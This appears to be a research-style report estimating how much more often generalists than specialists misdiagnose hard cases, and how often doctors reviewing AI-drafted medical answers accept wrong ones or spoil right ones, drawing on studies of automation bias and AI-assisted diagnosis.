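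The number of errors found also depends on how specialised the second reader is. Among 1,303 body scans from emergency patients, core members of an abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the reports they reviewed, while colleagues who only partly worked in that division found them in 2.0%. The core members may have recognised errors that the others missed, but they may also have been quicker to call a difference major.

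### Evidence that the gap is small

The largest study in the double-reading review found no difference between chest radiologists and other radiologists in the total rate of incorrect diagnoses. *Evaluation of competence in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Cascade et al., 2001) covered 485,661 chest X-rays at one academic department from 1994 to 1999. When radiologists disagreed about an X-ray, a panel later judged anonymously whether the first reader had missed something and how obvious it was. The panel classified 243 misses, one for every 2,000 X-rays. In 59 of these, the first reader missed something that radiologists should catch most or nearly all of the time, and non-chest radiologists made significantly more of these 59 misses than chest radiologists. But even if non-chest radiologists had made all 59, they would have made one for about every 5,100 X-rays they read.

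This is good evidence that serious misses that get noticed are rare in routine work, whichever kind of radiologist reads the X-ray. It is much weaker evidence about misses in general, because a miss entered the data only if a colleague happened to disagree. In another study from the double-reading review, radiologists reading 100 chest X-rays alone recognised only 33% of the lung cancers. Comparing chest radiologists with other radiologists also means comparing subspecialists with specialists, which does not show how well a family doctor would do.

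Studies of emergency head scans are more direct evidence that the gap is small. Neuroradiologists disagreed significantly with general radiologists on 0.4% of scans in one study and 0.7% of stroke scans in another. Neuroradiologists disagreed with each other more often, on 2% of a separate set of 1,000 cases, though those cases were more varied.

The evidence that specialists' patients do better is mixed. Smetana, Landon and Bindman (2007) reviewed 49 studies that compared generalist and specialist care for a single condition. Specialists had better outcomes in 24 studies, generalists had better outcomes in 4, and neither group did better in 13. In the other 8, the result depended on the outcome measured or on the physician's experience.

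The 24 studies favouring specialists were also weaker in that they less often accounted for characteristics of physicians and their practices, such as experience and computer support, that could explain a difference in outcomes. Smetana and colleagues looked for four such characteristics. Studies favouring specialists took them into account in 3% of possible instances, compared with 15% for studies that found no difference or favoured generalists.

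These results are compatible with a real gap in diagnosis, because a generalist can ask for help before an error reaches the patient, and some wrong diagnoses lead to the same treatment as the right one. The results suggest that a gap of 15 percentage points in diagnosis does not mean 15% more patients harmed.

### The rates side by side

| Cases | Number | Who set the right answer | Result | Source |
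|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, with dermatoscope | 100 studies, all skin cancers | Usually a biopsy | Sensitivity 49.5% for primary care, 85.7% for experienced dermatologists | Chen and colleagues |
| Common skin cancers | Same 100 studies | Usually a biopsy | Sensitivity 81.4% and 83.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Electrocardiogram tests | 78 studies | Usually an expert consensus | Accuracy 69% for practising physicians, 75% for cardiologists | NEJM Journal Watch |
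| Emergency electrocardiograms | 905 | Cardiologist; an expert settled mismatches | 22% discordant | *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects* |
| Lymphoma, all new cases in France | 42,145 samples | Reviewing expert | 17.4% major | The ASCO Post |
| Lymphoma, mandatory US review | About 1,000 | Reviewing centre | 14.8% major | Bowen and colleagues |
| Lymphoma, sent to Istanbul | 1,698 | One expert | 45.6% discordant, 20% with considerable treatment change | Özkaya and colleagues |
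| All cancers, Kolkata | 700 | Reviewing centre | 17% major | Dey and colleagues |
| Gynaecological cancer, Spain | 259 | Two specialists | 6.9% major | Minig and colleagues |
| Prostate biopsies | One study | Subspecialist | 44% discordant on grade, 10% with treatment change | Shepherd and Gordetsky |
| Emergency head scans | 1,081 | Neuroradiologist | 0.4% significant | *Added value of double reading* |
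| Children's scans, referred | 773 | Paediatric radiologist | 22% major | *Added value of double reading* |
| Chest X-rays | 485,661 | Peer review of known disagreements | 0.05% classified as misses | Cascade and colleagues |

### Why the gap varies

Much of the spread comes from how cases entered each study. Binmadi, Alhindi and colleagues (2023), in *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, found major disagreement in 43% of 138 mouth and jaw samples at a Saudi hospital. Most of the samples came from surgeons or other clinicians who wanted to confirm or refute the first diagnosis, and Binmadi and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the rate. In France, experts also disagreed more often with diagnoses that the first pathologist had marked as provisional, according to Cornell Lymphoma's *Expert Pathologic Review Demonstrates Notable Significance in Lymphoma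 Care*.

The way cases are selected can raise the rate of disagreement even when the readers have the same training. In a Norwegian study included in the double-reading review, radiologists chose which abdominal scans a colleague should reread, and 14% of the reports needed a clinically important change. The rate was 2.7% when an American department picked scans at random for group review. The studies differ in other ways, but doubtful cases seem to produce several times as many disagreements as random ones.

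The gap is wider for rare diseases because generalists get little practice with them. Özkaya and colleagues give this as a reason for the frequent disagreement over T-cell lymphomas, which are uncommon in Turkey. It may also explain why family doctors do much better on common skin cancers than on melanoma. *Recognition of skin malignancy by general practitioners* reports that British family doctors missed a third of skin cancers in a trial, including both melanomas. It also cites an Australian study in which family doctors recognised 91% of skin cancers and doctors at skin cancer clinics 94%. Australian family doctors see a lot of skin cancer because it is very common there.

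But rarity can't be the whole explanation. Özkaya and colleagues were surprised by how often the first hospital misdiagnosed the most common lymphoma. Many pathologists also struggled to grade follicular lymphoma, another common type. Grades divide a continuous range into steps, and doctors will disagree about tumours near a boundary whatever their training. Borderline categories therefore increase disagreement between doctors more than they widen the gap between specialists and generalists. This is probably true of the Gleason score, as it was of atypia in the breast biopsies.

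Most of these diagnoses also depend on recognising a visual pattern, which is hard to look up. For example, a stain can largely confirm mantle cell lymphoma, but a pathologist has to suspect the disease from the look of the cells before ordering the stain. In 7 of the 40 cases that the first hospital got wrong, nobody had ordered any such stains.

Practice with the patterns helps, and some of the benefit comes quickly. *Skin Cancer and Dermoscopy Training for Primary Care Physicians* describes a two-day course that raised doctors' sensitivity for skin cancer from 57.8% to 71.8% on photographs, and to 83.9% when they could also use dermatoscope images. Specificity rose from 58.5% to 66.1% with photographs alone and 78% with both, so the doctors had become better at telling lesions apart and were not just calling more of them cancer. They were tested on images rather than in a clinic, and the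 study does not establish how long the skill lasts.

Later gains seem to be slower. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test of 652 physicians on 1,117 standardised skin cases. Those with less than three years of experience scored about 68%, and those with more than ten years scored 74.2%, according to CasesBlog's *Dermatologists are at their best at 10 years of experience* (2026).

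Some of the apparent gap comes from poor samples and missing tests rather than from differences in knowledge. Dey and colleagues found many samples that the first laboratory had preserved or stained badly, and smaller hospitals often lacked the antibody stains and genetic tests needed to identify a tumour. Laurent, Gaulard and Brousset (2017), in *Expert central review in lymphoma diagnosis. Is there a need?*, attribute the high error rate in lymphoma to routine laboratories lacking both experience and tests. The range of 10 to 17 points for lymphoma therefore probably overstates the gap in expertise.

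### A range for ordinary and hard cases

For common conditions in unselected patients, a defensible estimate of the gap between specialists and generalists is 0 to 7 percentage points. The gap is near zero for chest X-rays and emergency head scans, and 6 points on electrocardiogram tests. For common skin cancers, it is 2 points in sensitivity and 7 in specificity.

A reasonable range for the gap between specialists and generalists on hard cases is 10 to 20 percentage points. Hard cases here are rare or easily confused diseases and cases that someone thought worth referring. The range covers the estimates for lymphoma and the children's hospital, but the gap for brain and spine scans is only 5 points. For melanoma, the gap in sensitivity is 36 to 39 points, so the range could badly understate how often generalists miss a particular dangerous disease. The 43% figure for mouth and jaw samples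 does not justify a wider range, because it comes from selected cases and has no independent reference standard.

A generalist's error rate is the specialist's error rate plus this gap. If specialists are wrong in 5% of ordinary cases and 10% of hard ones, generalists would be wrong in about 5% to 12% of ordinary cases and 20% to 30% of hard ones. These specialist rates are assumptions, although 10% is close to how often the breast pathology experts disagreed with their panel's verdict.

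Nearly all of these measurements concern diagnoses made from images, tissue or heart tracings. The gap may be different for treatment decisions, because doctors can look up a guideline. For the heart patient, the range for hard cases still seems the better estimate for the vasodilator decision, since a doctor who doesn't know the disease would see no reason to look up the drug.

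## How often checkers accept a wrong answer

The error rates so far are for doctors working alone, who seem to get 20% to 30% of hard cases wrong outside their field. The second premise is that someone who errs when solving a case will often err when checking an answer to it. Researchers can test this by giving doctors AI answers with known mistakes and counting how many they catch, which gives s. In most of these experiments, doctors caught at most half of the mistakes, even in their own field.

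### Why checking could be easier or harder than solving

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that checking an answer is a different mental task from producing one. A written answer gives the checker something to look up, and it may contradict what they already know. Checking can work well for medical notes made by speech recognition. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewers probably did well because they could compare the note with what the speaker had said.

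According to the same review, omissions are harder to find because the checker has to notice something that isn't on the page. If the heart patient's plan doesn't mention that the vasodilator is dangerous, a doctor who doesn't already know this will find no contradiction in the plan.

A proposed answer can also influence what the checker looks for. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that doctors who see a diagnosis first may look for signs that fit it instead of examining the case thoroughly. By contrast, doctors who ask a colleague for advice have usually looked at the case first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If so, a family doctor may be less likely to question an AI's plan for a rare heart disease than one for ordinary high blood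 pressure.

### Doctors checking AI in their own field

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated a task that many doctors now do every day, checking AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises the study, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so s was about 0.33, and only one physician fixed all four.

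Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccines
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of physicians sent the faulty message unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited the message but left the error in.

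A lack of expertise can't explain much of this, because primary care physicians are expected to recognise ketoacidosis. Trust is a more likely explanation. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Serious errors may be rarer in real use than in this study, where four of the 18 drafts contained them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites a simulation in oncology where about 7% of drafts by GPT-4, now an old model, risked severe harm or death. If doctors pay less attention when drafts are usually sound, they could miss an even larger share of the errors that remain.

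The simulation had only 20 physicians and four errors, and nobody wrote replies without AI for comparison. Some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis in the patient's message even without AI, and some may have noticed the typo and considered it harmless.

Specialists also accept faulty answers. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked senior surgeons to rate five language models' answers to 15 detailed scenarios. Another panel of senior surgeons had written the scenarios, the reference answers and ten rating criteria, such as patient safety. After rating the answers once, the raters saw the reference answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% from unfavourable to favourable, so they had missed faults about three times as often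 as they had wrongly found them.

The 7.57% is a share of all ratings, including those for sound answers. To get the share of faults that the surgeons missed, we have to divide 7.57% by the share of ratings that ended up unfavourable. The models' median scores averaged about 0.75 out of 1, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the ratings were unfavourable. If so, the surgeons missed about 30% of the faults at first (7.57 / 25), and s was about 0.7. If the unfavourable share was between 15% and 40%, s would be between 0.5 and 0.8.

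This estimate could be too high or too low. Some surgeons may have left a mistaken rating unchanged because they disliked changing their minds, while others may have deferred to a reference answer that was just a different acceptable plan. The surgeons also graded against a checklist that told them to consider safety, which a doctor signing off on a plan may not have. Leon and colleagues report a rate of 10.16% for changes to unfavourable on the five most heavily weighted criteria, but this equals the sum of the other two percentages, so it may be the total rate of revision.

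### The same wrong advice for experts and non-experts

To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers need to give the same wrong advice to people who know more and people who know less. In a 2021 experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues did this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was right for six patients and wrong for two, and the wrong ones came with plausible supporting findings.

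Human experts wrote all of the advice. The researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, and this made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. The results have not gone out of date as older tests of AI accuracy have, because no real AI was involved and they concern how doctors respond to a wrong suggestion. However, a current model might produce more persuasive arguments for its mistakes.

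The experiment counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct response, whatever the doctor suggested instead, so it measures s directly. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected neither. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% rejected neither. The rest rejected one, so s is about 0.50 for radiologists and 0.38 for the others.

The 12-point difference in s understates the gap in skill, because the non-radiologists also rejected more of the *right* diagnoses, about 25% compared with 10% for radiologists. If we count a rejected wrong diagnosis as a hit and a rejected right one as a false alarm, d′, the measure of skill used earlier for melanoma, is about 1.3 for radiologists and 0.4 for the other doctors. The non-radiologists rated the quality of wrong advice almost as highly as that of right advice.

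Experience within a field also seems to help checkers reject wrong answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with help from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists classified 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was correct, the groups were within three percentage points of each other. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right would therefore see almost no benefit from experience.

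These percentages are minimum values for s, because a radiologist who rejected the suggestion but chose another wrong category would count as wrong. The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms, which is probably more often than a hospital would tolerate.

A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, shows a similar pattern for false alarms. In some scans, the AI had marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clear without AI, but only 23% with the false markings. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. The study had only nine readers, and each percentage is based on 30 readings.

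But Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, found no advantage for experts. They had 22 doctors watch videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn into cancer, and decide whether each showed abnormal growth. When the AI was wrong, the experts were right in 14 of 42 assessments (33%) and the non-experts in 41 of 112 (37%). Only four of the doctors were experts, and they had treated an average of 33 cases, compared with 19 for the others, so the two groups may not have differed much in skill.

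| Task | Checkers | Right with right advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Radiologists | 90% | 50% |
| Chest X-rays | Internal and emergency medicine doctors | 75% | 38% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Barrett's oesophagus | Experts | 81% | 33% |
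| Barrett's oesophagus | Non-experts | 81% | 37% |

Only the chest X-ray experiment compares doctors inside a field with doctors outside it. The others compare more and less experienced doctors who do the same job, which may not be a good substitute.

Larger studies rarely address this question. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies that each had at least 30 clinicians. Researchers examined expertise more often than any other factor, in 34 studies, but only two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Of the ten studies that looked at how expertise affected clinicians' decisions, five found that experts followed the AI less often and five found no clear relationship.

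How often experts agree with an AI is a poor guide to how often they accept its wrong answers, because doctors can disagree with right answers too. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* has the same limitation, despite covering 159,630 electrocardiograms from routine practice. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7% of the automated reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. We can't tell from these rates which changes were corrections.

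### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can defend its answer in fluent prose and cite sources. This should help a checker look things up, but it can also make a mistake more convincing.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines or a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether the AI was right:

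| | Physicians right alone | Physicians right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| AI wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

In 48 of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, the physician had started with the right answer. They kept it in 31 of those cases (65%) and gave it up in 17. Their choice seems to have depended on the cited passages. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

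This weakens the idea that checking is easier because the answer can be looked up. A passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without supporting the claim, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. The numbers are small, though, and being persuaded by the AI's answer may also have led physicians to read the passages more generously, since they saw the answer before rating them. They were also told not to consult anything else, whereas a doctor at work could open the full guideline.

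How a model presents its answer may matter as much as who checks it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, some with advice from GPT-4. One group saw a single diagnosis, another saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and a third saw a ranked list of five. When the model was wrong, radiologists in the first two groups gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time. Those who saw the list gave its wrong top entry 63% to 80% of the time.

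Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering a sixth possibility. But the model made only four to seven mistakes per format, and not always on the same cases, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases. Radiologists in the first two groups did not repeat 69% to 75% of the wrong diagnoses, but this is also an optimistic estimate of s, because they typed their diagnoses freely and someone who wrote down a different wrong diagnosis would count as having resisted the advice.

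AI errors can still mislead doctors who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version had none. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

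Doctors may also read a case correctly and still accept a wrong treatment plan. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents, who are doctors in specialist training, saw incorrect risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they classified the breast image correctly, they chose a treatment plan that followed the wrong estimate. They combined a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. This is a reason for caution about estimates of s based on diagnosis alone, because the heart patient's doctor has to check a treatment plan.

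### Errors the checker would have made anyway

A checker may accept a wrong AI answer because they gave up their own correct answer, which is automation bias, or because they couldn't solve the case themselves. Three studies recorded what the same doctors concluded without AI, so we can distinguish these two explanations.

When doctors failed to correct a wrong AI answer, they had usually got the case wrong without AI too. The clearest example is the lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's diagnosis was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93 (87%), the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, they had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. In the Barrett's oesophagus trial, doctors were wrong in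 99 assessments where the AI was wrong, and they had also been wrong without AI in 79 of them (80%). For the dermatology questions, the figure was 44 of 61 (72%).

We can write this as a formula. Among the AI's wrong answers, let u be the share of cases that the checker would solve correctly alone, r the share of those in which the checker sticks to the right answer, and c the share of the remaining cases in which the checker finds the right answer anyway. Then

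s = u × r + (1 − u) × c

This counts a mistake as caught only if the checker ends up with the right answer, so it slightly understates s when there are more than two possible answers.

| | u | r | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Barrett's oesophagus | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

The low values of c are strong evidence for the second premise. If recognising a bad answer were much easier than finding a good one, some doctors who could not solve a case should still have noticed that the AI's answer was wrong and worked out the right one. This happened in none of 44 opportunities in the dermatology study and in five of 84 in the Barrett's study, so doctors who could not solve a case were almost no use for checking the AI's answer, at least when it was wrong.

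The values of u also show that doctors working alone were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong than on the rest, so some cases must be hard for both. Their unaided error rate was 29% over all the dermatology questions but 48% where the AI was wrong. For Barrett's oesophagus, the rates were 31% and 55%. In both studies, the error rate was about 1.7 times as high where the AI was wrong as it was overall. A generalist's average error rate will therefore understate how often they miss an AI's errors.

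### A range for s

These relationships give a rough prediction of s from the error rates of doctors working alone. Suppose a generalist gets 20% to 30% of hard cases wrong. Multiplying by 1.7 gives an error rate of 34% to 51% on the cases that the AI gets wrong, so u is between 0.49 and 0.66. If r is 0.7 and c is close to zero, s is between 0.34 and 0.46. A specialist who gets 10% of hard cases wrong would have a u of 0.83 and an s of 0.58. These estimates assume that the pattern from two studies, one of skin and one of the gullet, holds for other diseases.

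In direct measurements, the share of wrong answers that checkers catch inside their own field runs from about 0.2 for inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms to about 0.7 for the cardiac surgeons. Many of the values lie between 0.33 and 0.50. A reasonable range is 0.3 to 0.7, with 0.5 as a working value. Values near the top of the range suit very experienced readers and answers with checkable reasoning, while values near the bottom suit long series of mostly correct drafts.

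The only direct measurement for checkers outside their field is 0.38, from the chest X-rays. The prediction from error rates is similar, and the inexperienced radiologists show that s can be as low as 0.2. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 seems fair, with 0.35 as a working value. The two ranges overlap a lot, so a careful generalist may well catch more than a hurried specialist. The difference of 0.15 between the working values is less certain than either range, because it depends mainly on one experiment with eight X-rays.

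Both ranges are averages over many kinds of mistake, and s for a particular mistake can be far lower. If a family doctor doesn't know why the heart patient should avoid the vasodilator, u would be zero for that decision and s would be close to zero.

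## How often checkers reject or spoil a right answer

A checker can also harm patients when the AI is right, for instance by taking the heart patient off the blood thinner. The share of right answers that checkers spoil, f, matters more as AI improves, because there are more right answers to spoil. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in f affects nine times as many patients as a one-point fall in s.

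Three studies provide evidence about f and complete the test of the second premise. They cover simulated primary care, questions that generalists sent to specialists, and inherited heart disease. Only the primary care study used doctors purely as checkers. In the other two, doctors wrote their own plans with an AI's help, so those results are weaker evidence about f.

### Physicians editing AI case notes

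In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues used 60 simulated consultations to test the sign-off arrangement from the heart patient example. Patient actors played each scenario with AMIE and with two groups of clinicians, who, like AMIE, had to hold back their advice. One group was 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other was 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

Twenty primary care physicians with more experience then reviewed and edited the notes. They had a median of 12 years in practice, and all had supervised other clinicians. The researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient's outcome, and did not tell them who had written each note. Distrust of AI is therefore unlikely to explain how they treated AMIE's notes, although these were much longer than the clinicians' and the physicians may have recognized them by their length.

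Independent evaluators judged the diagnoses before and after the edits.

| Who wrote the note | Edits improved the diagnosis | Edits did not improve it |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Early-career physicians | 20% | 80% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 16.7% | 83.3% |

The 93.3% overstates the problem, because many of AMIE's diagnoses left little room for improvement. An automated grader found the right diagnosis at the top of the list in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other clinicians. It is more worrying that the physicians' edits made 13 of AMIE's 60 diagnoses (21.7%) worse, while improving 4 and leaving the quality of 43 unchanged. When clinicians had written the notes, the edits generally raised diagnostic quality.

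The same editing habits could produce both results. Suppose a physician replaces 20 of every 100 diagnoses, chosen at random, with their own, and is right 70% of the time. The number of right diagnoses among those 20 would fall from 16 to 14 if the notes were 80% accurate, but rise from 10 to 14 if they were 50% accurate. Vedadi and colleagues similarly suggest that the contrast may be partly regression towards the mean. To improve on a good draft, a checker has to know more than its author or be good at choosing which answers to change.

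The physicians did better at correcting errors in the patient's history. AMIE sometimes invented or misreported details, and the physicians consistently fixed them, probably because they could check the note against the transcript. Their edits also improved AMIE's follow-up recommendations, but generally made its choice of tests worse. Overall, the edits did not improve the diagnoses or treatment plans by a statistically significant amount.

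The 19 evaluators were also primary care physicians, with the same median experience as the physicians whose edits they judged. They had the intended answer to each scenario, which makes their verdicts on the diagnoses fairly credible. Having that answer is less help in deciding whether a patient needs another test or an earlier follow-up visit. Evaluators said the physicians had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of AMIE's cases, but some of this may be ordinary disagreement between equally qualified doctors. Specialists might have judged more or fewer of the edits harmful.

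The set-up may also have made the physicians look worse than they would in a clinic. They had no training in this kind of review. They could request a follow-up consultation but couldn't ask the patient a quick question, and they made some edits to shorten the note or suit it to billing.

The 13 spoiled diagnoses are 22% of the 60, but f counts only right answers. If all 13 were among the 49 that the automated grader marked right, f would be 13/49, or about 0.27. That estimate is probably too high, because an evaluator could lower a rating without thinking that a right diagnosis had become wrong. The physicians were working largely within their own field, so the result doesn't show what happens when an AI has specialist knowledge that its checker lacks.

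### Generalists with an AI consultant

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as a test of AI systems, and now also includes a randomised study of doctors.

The cases came from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford. Three physicians looked for important, sufficiently detailed questions in ten specialties and changed details that might identify a patient. Specialists then reviewed the cases and the recommended care. The final set had 100 cases, ten from each specialty.

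To score answers to these cases, the researchers had eight language models propose both good and bad actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A plan loses points for leaving out an action rated 7 or higher and for including one rated 3 or lower.

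The overall score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of a plan's actions that are appropriate and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones.

In April 2026, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six cases. They did two without AI, two with the option of chatting with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Because every physician worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

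But physicians with AI help still scored below many AI systems working alone. In the chat transcripts, GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate action that the physician then left out of the plan, which helps explain the gap. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both what they actually wrote and what GPT-5.4 had told them, because the physicians also had good ideas that the AI had missed.

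Adopting every suggestion would not be a safe rule in general. It worked here partly because more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, which a physician can fix by adding what is missing. The rule would not stop the heart patient from getting the vasodilator in the plan.

The scoring may also exaggerate how much the physicians left out. The automated grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors may not think belong in a reply to a specialist-level question. Because language models had drafted the list of actions, a good idea that no model had proposed might have earned no credit. These problems also affect AI systems' scores, but a busy doctor who writes briefly probably loses more points than a model does.

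Wu and colleagues also tried AI reviewers instead of human ones. They had models revise their own answers, revise another model's answer, or combine several independent answers into one. Reviewing another model's answer worked better than self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. But the gains from review depended on a strong model doing the final review, and a poorly chosen combination could make the answers worse. The primary care physicians' edits fit the same pattern, since a reviewer weaker than the author can spoil a good draft.

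### General cardiologists and inherited heart disease

The AMIE studies in cardiology come closest to the heart patient's case. They also avoid a weakness of the primary care study, because their evaluators were subspecialists who knew more about the field than the general cardiologists they evaluated.

An early version of *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which three general cardiologists assessed 204 patients from their test reports. Two months later, the cardiologists saw assessments by AMIE, an AI system, beside their own and could revise their own. They changed 195 of the 204. Subspecialists who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised assessment for 63.7% of patients and the original for 3.4%.

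The cardiologists seem to have used AMIE's advice selectively, since AMIE alone had made clinically significant errors more often than they had. But nobody revised an assessment without AMIE's help, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. The 3.4% measures how often a doctor's own answer got worse after they saw the AI's, so it doesn't estimate f, which is how often a doctor fails to use a right answer from the AI.

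The current evidence is the randomised trial that O'Sullivan and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Nine general cardiologists at Stanford assessed 107 patients. Each patient was assessed by two of them, one with AMIE's help and one without. The assisted cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions. Both cardiologists could see the original scans and heart tracings, while AMIE had only the written reports.

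| Subspecialists' judgement | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| Left out important content | 37.4% | 17.8% |
| Preferred overall (20.6% were ties) | 32.7% | 46.7% |

AMIE's help therefore roughly halved both kinds of mistake. In the trial's supplement, O'Sullivan and colleagues used a language model to sort the subspecialists' comments. Comments on errors with drugs or devices fell from seven without AMIE to two with it, and those on missed genetic or family screening fell from ten to five. One cardiologist working alone did not consider a blood thinner for atrial fibrillation, the same treatment the heart patient needs. But a cardiologist using AMIE brought up a drug for obstructed blood flow in a patient who had no obstruction.

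The trial can't provide a value for f, because the subspecialists did not judge AMIE's assessments separately. The assisted cardiologists reported that AMIE had missed something in 6.5% of cases, but the subspecialists found important content missing from 17.8% of the final assessments. AMIE may have left out some of that content without the cardiologist noticing (a false acceptance), and the cardiologist may have dropped some that AMIE had included (a false rejection). The trial also doesn't show whether the cardiologists improved AMIE's advice or made it worse.

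The study also has more ordinary limits. Only one subspecialist judged each pair of assessments. The evaluators worked at the centre where researchers had refined AMIE's instructions, so they may have favoured the kind of assessment AMIE was instructed to write. The cardiologists worked from records and did not meet the patients.

### Why doctors leave good advice unused

One explanation is that generalists lack the knowledge to recognise good advice. In the chest X-ray experiment, doctors from other fields rejected 25% of right diagnoses, compared with 10% for radiologists. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 26.8% of decisions, clinicians who saw an AI's recommended treatment chose a plan that the AI had mentioned, compared with 8.0% for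 clinicians without AI. This difference was not significantly larger for good advice than for poor advice.

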